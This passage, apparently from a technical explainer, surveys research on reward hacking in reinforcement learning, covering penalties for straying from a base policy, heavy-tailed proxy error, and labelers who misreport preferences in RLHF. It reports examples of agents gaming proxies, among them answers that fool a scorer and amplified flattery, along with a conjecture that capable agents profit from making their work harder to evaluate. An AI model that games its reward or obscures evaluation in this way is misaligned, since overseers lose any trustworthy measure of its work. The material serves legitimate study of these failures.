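Suppose an agent has one state and three actions, a, b and c, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 0 and proxy rewards of 3, 2 and 0. It starts by choosing each action with probability 1/3, which gives a true value of 1.67. The fastest way to raise the proxy is to shift probability from c to the other two actions, mostly to a. When the probability of c reaches zero, the agent takes a with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.4, and the true value is 2.4. The only way to raise the proxy further is to shift probability from b to a, which lowers the true value until it reaches 2, when the agent always takes a.

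The visit counts of the possible policies form a region with flat boundaries, and here the agent has reached the boundary where c has zero probability. Inside the region, moving in the proxy's direction always increases the true reward if the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees. When the agent has to move along a boundary, it can no longer follow the proxy's direction exactly, and the direction it takes instead may lower the true reward.

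Suppose the designer knows that the two arrows are at most θ apart. A step at an angle φ to the proxy's arrow could be up to φ + θ from the true one, so it is certain to help only if φ + θ is below 90 degrees. This means the proxy return gained per unit of distance in visit counts must stay above sin θ times the length of the proxy's arrow. In the example, θ is about 38 degrees. Dropping c follows the proxy's arrow exactly, so φ is zero and the step is allowed. Moving from b to a has a φ of about 71 degrees, which brings the sum to about 109, so the rule stops the agent before that step, at 2.4.

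In the paper's experiments, this rule prevented every drop in the true return, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. It loses reward because it guards against the worst true reward consistent with θ. If the true reward in the example had been identical to the proxy, the agent would have stopped at 2.6 when it could safely have gone on to 3. The losses were smaller when the proxy was closer to the true reward. The designer also needs a correct upper limit on θ. If the assumed angle is too small, the agent may do as badly as it would with no stopping rule.

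### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues start from how people choose proxies. A traffic engineer might use average speed as a proxy for short journeys because the two are correlated with ordinary drivers on the road. So the paper requires a proxy to be correlated with the true reward over the states and actions that a trusted base policy visits, and calls the proxy hackable if fully optimising it gives a lower true return than the base policy. This is less strict than the definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which misranking two policies is enough to make a proxy hackable.

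In a traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the motorway's on-ramps. The cars already on the motorway went faster, while those on the ramps waited indefinitely.

A high correlation between the proxy and true rewards does not by itself prevent hacking. In the earlier example, a language model's base policy gives bad answers 50% of the time, good answers 49% of the time and answers that fool the scorer 1% of the time. These answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 0 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2, so the two rewards have a correlation of 0.92 under the base policy. A model that fully optimised the proxy would always fool the scorer, and its true reward would fall from 0.49 to 0.

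Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty for straying from the base policy can prevent this. Let r be the correlation, and let σ and σ′ be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the base policy. Let χ² measure how far the new policy's visits differ from the base policy's. To calculate it, we divide the new frequency of each state and action by the old one, average this ratio over the new policy's visits and subtract 1. With returns measured per step, the theorem states that

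(gain in true return)/σ ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in proxy return)/σ′ − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

If the right-hand side is positive, the true return must have risen. The designer can estimate everything on that side without observing the true reward, except the correlation, which has to come from the data used to learn the proxy or from a reasonable guess.

If the language model draws at random from the top half of its answers, like the quantiliser in the previous section, χ² is 1 and the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.32, while the actual gain is 0.49. For the model that always fools the scorer, χ² is 99 and the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.50, while the actual loss is 0.49. The guarantee is a lower bound and doesn't always move with the true return. If the model draws from the top tenth instead of the top half, χ² is about 1.65 and the guarantee rises to 0.35, but the actual gain falls to 0.41.

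Developers who train language models on human preferences usually use a different penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It averages the logarithm of the frequency ratio and compares the actions in each state instead of the visits. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that comparing actions isn't enough when actions have lasting effects. In a diabetes simulator whose proxy rewards saving money on insulin, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time can stay close to the base policy in its actions while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee a lower limit on the true return.

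The experiments compared the penalties in five environments. The table shows the median true return over five training runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL on actions | Proxy, χ² on visits | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
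| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The proxy always led to a worse result than the base policy without a penalty, and a better one with the χ² penalty on visits, though in the pandemic simulator that penalty achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. For the chatbot, which answers only once, comparing visits is equivalent to comparing actions. These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, which a designer who can't measure the true reward wouldn't know. The χ² penalty did well over a wider range of strengths, so choosing the exact strength matters less.

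*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) raises a more basic objection to the KL penalty. Whether the penalty works depends on how common very large errors in the proxy are. If they are rare enough (the error is "light-tailed"), loosening the penalty leads to policies with arbitrarily high true value. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no better than the base model.

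Suppose, for example, that the proxy overrates one in 10¹² of the base model's answers by a million. A model that gives such an answer once in a thousand times raises its average proxy reward by about 1,000, yet its KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.02, because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. The other 99.9% of its answers are unchanged, so its true value barely changes. With a light tail, in which errors above t have a probability of e⁻ᵗ, the proxy would overrate the same rare answers by only about 28, and the same KL divergence would raise the average proxy reward by only about 0.03.

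The χ² penalty partly closes this gap. In the example, χ² is about a million while KL is 0.02. The gain in proxy return never exceeds σ′ times the square root of χ², so if σ′ is finite, a cap on χ² also caps what the agent can gain from rare errors. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They warn that future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed error, since heavy tails are common in the real world.

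### Predicting where effort goes

Measures of size say how bad hacking can get, but a designer would also like to know what form it will take. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, borrow a model that Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom developed in 1991 for employees with several tasks, some of them hard to measure. An agent divides a limited effort among several qualities of its work, such as accuracy, politeness and brevity. The designer gives quality i a weight wᵢ, and the evaluation rewards only some of the qualities, with weights rᵢ. The agent acts as if it maximised a blend of the two, in which the evaluation counts for a share λ. The distortion index is the agent's effective weight divided by the designer's:

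Dᵢ = λrᵢ/wᵢ + (1 − λ) for a quality that the evaluation measures, and Dᵢ = 1 − λ for one that it doesn't.

Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts too little effort into the unmeasured qualities whenever λ is above zero. They propose calculating the index before deployment, since developers can read the rᵢ off a reward model. In their explanation of flattery, the reward model overweights pleasing the user if raters find it hard to tell pleasing answers from correct ones.

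The paper also claims that the agent overinvests in any measured quality with rᵢ above wᵢ. This can fail when the evaluation overrewards another quality even more. Suppose the designer weights three qualities equally at 1, the evaluation rewards the first two at 2 and 10 and ignores the third, and λ is 0.5. The index is then 1.5, 5.5 and 0.5. If the quality achieved is the square root of the effort, the best division is a third each, but the agent spends 7% of its effort on the first quality, 92% on the second and 1% on the third. The first quality therefore gets too little effort even though its index is above 1. The index still ranks the qualities correctly here, from the most overserved to the most neglected, so it is safer to read it as a ranking than as a threshold.

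It also gives every unmeasured quality the same value and requires the designer to list and weight the qualities that matter, but designers need proxies because they lack that knowledge. Wang and Huang leave experimental tests to future work.

Their argument about tools does not need exact weights. Each tool an agent can use adds at least one quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities and 100 tools at least 5,050. An evaluation that covers two qualities per tool would then cover at most 36% of them with 10 tools and 4% with 100. Wang and Huang also conjecture that, beyond some level of capability, an agent gains more by making its work harder to evaluate than by doing it better. Their analysis of this is partial, because they haven't shown in general that the benefit of interfering with the evaluation keeps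 growing relative to its cost.

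## What happens when a reward is learned from people who can misreport?

A developer who can't write down a reward can try to learn one from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labelers pick the answer they prefer from pairs a model has written. The developer combines their choices into a reward function and trains the model to maximize it. Labelers who disagree about how the model should behave are like voters, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is relevant to how the developer combines their choices. The learned reward is a proxy, so the theorem of Skalse and colleagues is relevant to the training.

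Under the model of human error described earlier, a person who values one answer d more than another picks it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). People can therefore exaggerate a preference by choosing the answer they prefer more often than they would if they were honest.

### A robot with three owners

Suppose three housemates, A, B and C, share a robot that can clean the attic and the kitchen, each with any probability. Cleaning the attic is worth 1 to each of them. Cleaning the kitchen is worth 1.5 each to B and C, but −2 to A, who sleeps next to it. The totals are 3 for the attic and 1 for the kitchen, so the robot should clean both. The developer estimates each person's values from their comparisons and adds them up to get the robot's reward.

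An honest A rejects the clean kitchen in 88% of comparisons. If A is truthful about which option they prefer but exaggerates how strongly, rejecting the clean kitchen in 98% of comparisons, the estimate of A's value falls from −2 to −4, and the learned total for the kitchen falls from 1 to −1.

The robot starts by cleaning each room with probability 0.5, and training changes the two probabilities at speeds proportional to the learned totals.

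| Stage of training | Kitchen probability, A honest | True total, A honest | Kitchen probability, A exaggerates | True total, A exaggerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Attic probability reaches 1 | 0.67 | 3.67 | 0.33 | 3.33 |
| End | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

The exaggeration has no effect on the true total before training, but lowers it by 0.33 in the middle and by 1 at the end, when A gains 2 and B and C lose 1.5 each. The true total also rises from 2 to 3.33 and then falls to 3, as it can with any hackable proxy. A developer who compared only the start with the end would see an improvement and might not suspect anything.

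### What one strategic labeler can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* studies k labelers who each compare n pairs of answers. A labeler's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's d known features. An honest labeler chooses according to their true weights, with the random errors described above, and a strategic one chooses as if they had other weights. The developer wants to maximise the labelers' average return.

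Existing methods are not strategy-proof. One adds up cautious estimates of each labeler's reward. Suppose labeler 1 cares only about the first of two features and labeler 2 only about the second, each with weight 1. Answer a has features (0.5, 0.5) and answer b has (0.75, 0). With honest labels, a wins by 1 to 0.75, and labeler 1 gets 0.5. If labeler 1 labels as if their weights were (1, −1), pretending to dislike the second feature, b wins by 0.75 to 0.5, and labeler 1 gets 0.75. A similar lie works against a method that maximises the return of the worst-off labeler.

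When a learned reward adds up the labelers' reported weights, one labeler's misreport can wipe out nearly all of their true total value. Suppose answers have three features. Labelers 2 and 3 each give the first a weight of 0.5, labeler 1 gives the second a weight of 1, and nobody cares about the third. Answer a has features (0.99, 0, 0) and answer b has (0, 0.1, 0.995), so their true totals are 0.99 and 0.1. If labeler 1 claims to care only about the third feature, b wins by 0.995 to 0.99. Labeler 1 gains 0.1, and the true total falls by about 90%. Replacing 0.1 with a smaller positive number brings the loss as close to 100% as we like.

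### The price of strategy-proofness

Making the method strategy-proof also has a drawback, the worst-case shortfall of (k − 1)/k mentioned earlier, where k is the number of labelers. It applies if each labeler values the best answer at 1 and the worst at 0, however many comparisons the method uses. The shortfall is 2/3 with three labelers and 9/10 with ten.

To prove this, suppose some strategy-proof method always does better by a fixed margin. Take a single question with at least four possible answers, and give each answer its own feature so that labelers can value the answers in any way. Turn each ranking into a reward of 1 for the favourite, 1 − δ for the runner-up and almost nothing for the rest, where δ is tiny. Feeding these rewards into the method gives a voting rule, which is strategy-proof because the method is. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, either this rule has a dictator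 or at most two answers can win.

Suppose labeler 1 is the dictator and ranks x first and y second, while everybody else ranks y first and x last. Then x wins with an average return of 1/k, but y would have averaged almost 1. The shortfall is almost (k − 1)/k, which contradicts the assumption. If only two answers can win, suppose all the labelers rank the same two other answers highest. The method then returns something worth almost nothing, so the shortfall is even larger.

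For methods that use chance, the paper relies on Gibbard's result that strategy-proof schemes are mixtures of unilateral schemes, which depend on one labeler's report, and duple schemes, which can only choose between two fixed answers. Suppose each of k labelers has a favourite answer that is worthless to the others, and all of them share a runner-up that they value almost as much. Picking a labeler at random and choosing their favourite gives an average value of 1/k, while the shared runner-up would give almost 1. Duple schemes rarely help when many answers could have been the runner-up, because the two fixed answers are unlikely to include it.

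This part of the proof wrongly treats every unilateral scheme as a dictatorship. Drawing a labeler at random and tossing a coin between their top two answers is also strategy-proof, and it picks the shared runner-up half the time. The bound still holds if each labeler ranks many private favourites just above the shared answer. A unilateral scheme that treats all answers alike can't give the shared answer a higher probability than any of those favourites, because the labeler would then gain by swapping the two in their reported ranking. Treating answers differently doesn't improve the worst case.

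### Taking the median of the rewards

The paper avoids its own bound by making an extra assumption and using a median. The method estimates each labeler's weights separately, takes the median weight for each feature and looks for the policy with the highest return under these medians. Because the estimates are uncertain, it considers every set of weights that fits each labeler's data and picks the policy with the highest worst-case return.

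The housemates value a clean kitchen at −2, 1.5 and 1.5, so the median is 1.5. If A claims −4 instead of −2, the median is still 1.5. It would be 1.5 whatever A reported, because the other two values are both 1.5, so A can't make the robot less likely to clean the kitchen by misreporting.

With finitely many comparisons, honesty is only approximately best. An estimation error might give a labeler's weight the wrong sign, so a labeler can gain slightly by exaggerating a true preference to guard against this. Ignoring logarithms, the gain is at most a constant times κ√(d/n), so quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. κ is large if the labeler's comparisons reveal little about some policy that the method might choose. It must account for all policies because a lie could lead to any of them. The shortfall in average return is at most on the order of √(d/k) + k√(d/n), ignoring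 logarithms and a factor for how well the data cover the best policy.

The assumption is that the average features of the possible policies fill a box, so that the model can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. The robot with any cleaning probabilities satisfies this. If its battery lasts for only one room, it doesn't, and the median no longer protects against lies. Suppose the housemates have these values:

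| | Attic | Bedroom | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 1.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Median | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |

The robot cleans the bedroom, which is worth 2 to A. If A claims the bedroom is worth 0, the bedroom's median falls to 1 and the robot cleans the attic, which is worth 3 to A. The club that elected two candidates by separate votes had the same problem, since forbidding one combination of winners made a dictator unavoidable.

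The √(d/k) term also requires that the labelers' weights not be lopsided, a condition the paper leaves out. Otherwise the median does not approach the average as the number of labelers grows. If 60% of labelers give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it 3, the average is 0.6 but the median is −1, even with a million labelers, so the method pushes the feature in the wrong direction.

### Counting votes instead of strengths

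People can't exaggerate their preferences if the method ignores how strong those preferences are. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, consider a model that will face many questions, each a choice between two answers. For each question, the designer looks only at which answer each person prefers, and makes the model more likely to give an answer the more people prefer it. Voting honestly is each person's best choice on every question, and a person's return is a sum over questions, so it is also best overall, even without the box assumption.

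Drawing one person at random and letting them settle every question is strategy-proof and unanimous, and Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single fixed model can reproduce the average effects of this rule. In Hylland's theorem, such random dictatorships are the only strategy-proof and unanimous rules. Other rules also qualify here because everyone's preferences are linear in the same features, which rules out many preferences.

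They also prove that ordinary RLHF, which pools all the comparisons without recording who made them, has the same average effect as drawing a random labeler for each question and copying their choice, provided the training questions resemble those the model will face. If labelers always pick the answer they prefer, this method is strategy-proof. With the random errors assumed earlier, A can still shift the result by exaggerating, but only slightly. The robot would clean the kitchen 58% of the time if A were honest and 55% if A rejected cleaning it in 98% of comparisons.

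This seems to contradict an earlier finding by Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues, summarised in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), that RLHF acts like the rule that gives points for each place on the ballot, so annotators have a reason to misreport. The two results assume different amounts of optimisation. The model studied by Wojtowicz and colleagues answers in proportion to the votes. If the developer trains it further, until it always gives the answer with the highest reward, that answer is the winner on points. Annotators then have a reason to misreport again, just as Gibbard's voter 3 gained under the points rule by moving a rival to the bottom.

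The points rule can also go against a majority when everybody is honest. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) finds this problem in standard RLHF. Suppose three labelers rank the answers a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a. Answer a wins 60% of its comparisons, but b wins 70% because it always beats c. The model learns to give b, although three of the five labelers rank a first.

A random dictatorship, which lets one person drawn at random decide, can also cause large losses because it ignores how strong people's preferences are. Suppose nine people gain 0.1 each from some behaviour and a tenth loses 10. The random dictatorship chooses the behaviour 90% of the time, although it causes a net loss of 9.1. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss has no limit. They found much smaller losses in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model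 answers, where such lopsided conflicts didn't arise.

### Making lies expensive

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* looks at people who teach a robot by doing the task. The robot infers their rewards and then acts to maximise the total. Gibbard's theorem on lotteries applies, so any acceptable way of learning the rewards gives somebody a reason to demonstrate falsely.

Such a demonstration is easy to find when the robot uses one of a common family of algorithms, which match the average behaviour of all the demonstrators. If another person paints three fence panels and you want the robot to paint five, you can paint seven. The paper also gives a fast algorithm for finding a demonstration in the general case, so it doesn't rely on manipulation being hard to compute to prevent it.

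Honesty here depends on people having to live with the results of their own demonstrations. For example, a person who paints seven panels ends up with seven painted panels. Let β be the weight that people put on these direct results, compared with a weight of 1 on what the robot does. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M and the task has one step, a person who gives a false demonstration loses at least β and gains at most M, so honesty is best whenever β is above M. The paper states the same threshold for tasks of any length, but over T steps the robot's behaviour can be worth up to T × M, so β must be above T × M.

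A smaller β still helps. The paper calculates its effect on plurality voting with three voters, three alternatives and random tie-breaking. Each voter's three utilities add up to 1, and all such combinations are equally likely. If the other two voters vote for your second and third choices, an honest vote leads to a three-way tie with an expected utility of 1/3, while voting for your second choice makes it win. With β = 0, lying is better if your utility for your second choice is more than 1/3, which is true for 1/3 of all combinations. With β = 1, you also receive your utility for whatever you vote for. Lying is then better only if your utility for your second choice is above the midpoint between 1/3 and your utility for your favourite, which is true for 1/9 of all combinations. For utilities of 0.55, 0.4 and 0.05, lying is best with β = 0 and honesty is best with β = 1.

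In a small simulated world, a strategic demonstrator became honest once β exceeded about 100. This condition is hard to meet because a robot that acts on one demonstration a thousand times makes its direct results a thousand times less important by comparison.

### Do real raters misreport?

People change their behaviour when they know that an algorithm is learning from it. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) had 750 people listen to songs on a custom music player. Those told that the algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes clicked these buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it mainly used listening time. Nearly half said they also adapted their behaviour to the algorithm on real platforms, and some ignored content they liked to avoid getting too much of it. These listeners were shaping only their own recommendations, so nobody was trying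 to outvote others.

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested whether people would give up money to influence a system that others would use. Participants accepted or rejected offered shares of $10, and a rejection left both sides with nothing. Those who believed that their choices would train an AI rejected more offers of $3 or less, even when only other people would later face the AI. However, participants received only 5% of their earnings from one of 24 rounds, so rejecting $3 cost them less than a cent on average.

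These participants may not have been acting strategically. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), Treiman, Ho and Kool found over five experiments that the habit persisted after people learned that their choices no longer trained anything. Later experiments in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025) suggested that people were following intuition rather than working out what would benefit them.

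Paid annotators have a simpler motive to misreport. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) cites evidence that many workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk lie about their experience or background to get better-paid tasks. Futurism reports on internal documents, obtained by *Inc.*, in which the data company Scale AI described contributors submitting gibberish and AI-written text while they were supposed to be training Google's models. This is evidence of people seeking better pay or saving effort. None of these studies caught paid labelers steering a model towards their own values.

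### Paying for honest labels

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that it is hard to pay people for honest comparisons because there is usually no true label to check them against, and two honest people can prefer different answers. Peer prediction instead scores each person against the others. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) uses the fact that if a is better than b, people are likelier to rank a above some third item than to rank b above it. Somebody who reports that a is better can therefore receive a bonus if one colleague ranks a above the third item and a penalty if another ranks b above it. Honesty is then the best response to honest colleagues, which is weaker than strategy-proofness because it depends on what the others do.

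Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, add that existing peer-prediction schemes that avoid strong assumptions guarantee honesty only if people value each extra point of score equally. A worker who must reach a threshold score to keep the job doesn't value points this way. For yes-or-no reports, they propose a scheme that extends the guarantee to anyone who prefers a higher score. But these schemes reward only the report, so a labeler who cares enough about the model's behaviour could accept a lower score to influence it.

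Hao and Duan reward workers with influence instead of money. Their platform gives more weight to workers whose reports turn out to be accurate, for example about traffic that road sensors later measure. Honest reporting is then each worker's best strategy, and the platform's loss compared with always following the most accurate worker grows only like √T over T rounds. Under the median, this loss grows in proportion to T, because the median never gives full weight to the best worker. The method needs facts to check reports against, so it can't settle disagreements about values.

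### Repairing one step at a time

Honest mistakes remain a problem here, as they did with payments. If A sincerely rates the clean kitchen −4 instead of −2, the learned reward is the same as when A exaggerated. Taking the median would limit the effect of A's mistake, but not of a mistake shared by B and C.

Labelers often share mistakes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions can shift many annotators' choices in the same direction, in which case hiring more of them doesn't average out the error. Some labels may not express a preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Training can then amplify an honest bias, as it amplified A's lie. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows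 that if flattering answers are over-represented among those with the highest learned reward, picking the highest-reward answer from a larger sample produces more flattery.

Better optimisation doesn't correct a manipulated reward either. A perfect optimiser leaves the kitchen dirty because doing so maximises the reward A manipulated. Stopping training early would limit the damage if A told the same lie, but A can adapt. If A knows that training will stop when the attic's probability reaches 1, reporting −6 instead of −4 is enough to bring the kitchen's probability down to 0 by then.

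Early stopping is a safeguard against hacking, but it can undo the median rule's repair to the first step by making the rule manipulable. With full training, the rule is strategy-proof because only the sign of each median matters, so a housemate whose reported sign is right cannot gain by changing the number. If training stops early, the size matters too. Suppose B values a clean kitchen at only 0.5, so that the medians are 1 for the attic and 0.5 for the kitchen. When the attic's probability reaches 1, the kitchen's has reached 0.75. If B claims 1.5 instead, the kitchen's median rises to 1.5 and its probability reaches 1 in the same time.

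The developer could keep reports honest by using only the majority vote on each room, setting the learned reward to 1 for any room that most housemates want clean. B would then gain nothing by exaggerating, no matter when training stopped. But this reward gives the same value to the attic and the kitchen, whose true totals are now 3 and 0. A robot that cleaned the kitchen more often and the attic slightly less often would gain proxy reward and lose true reward.
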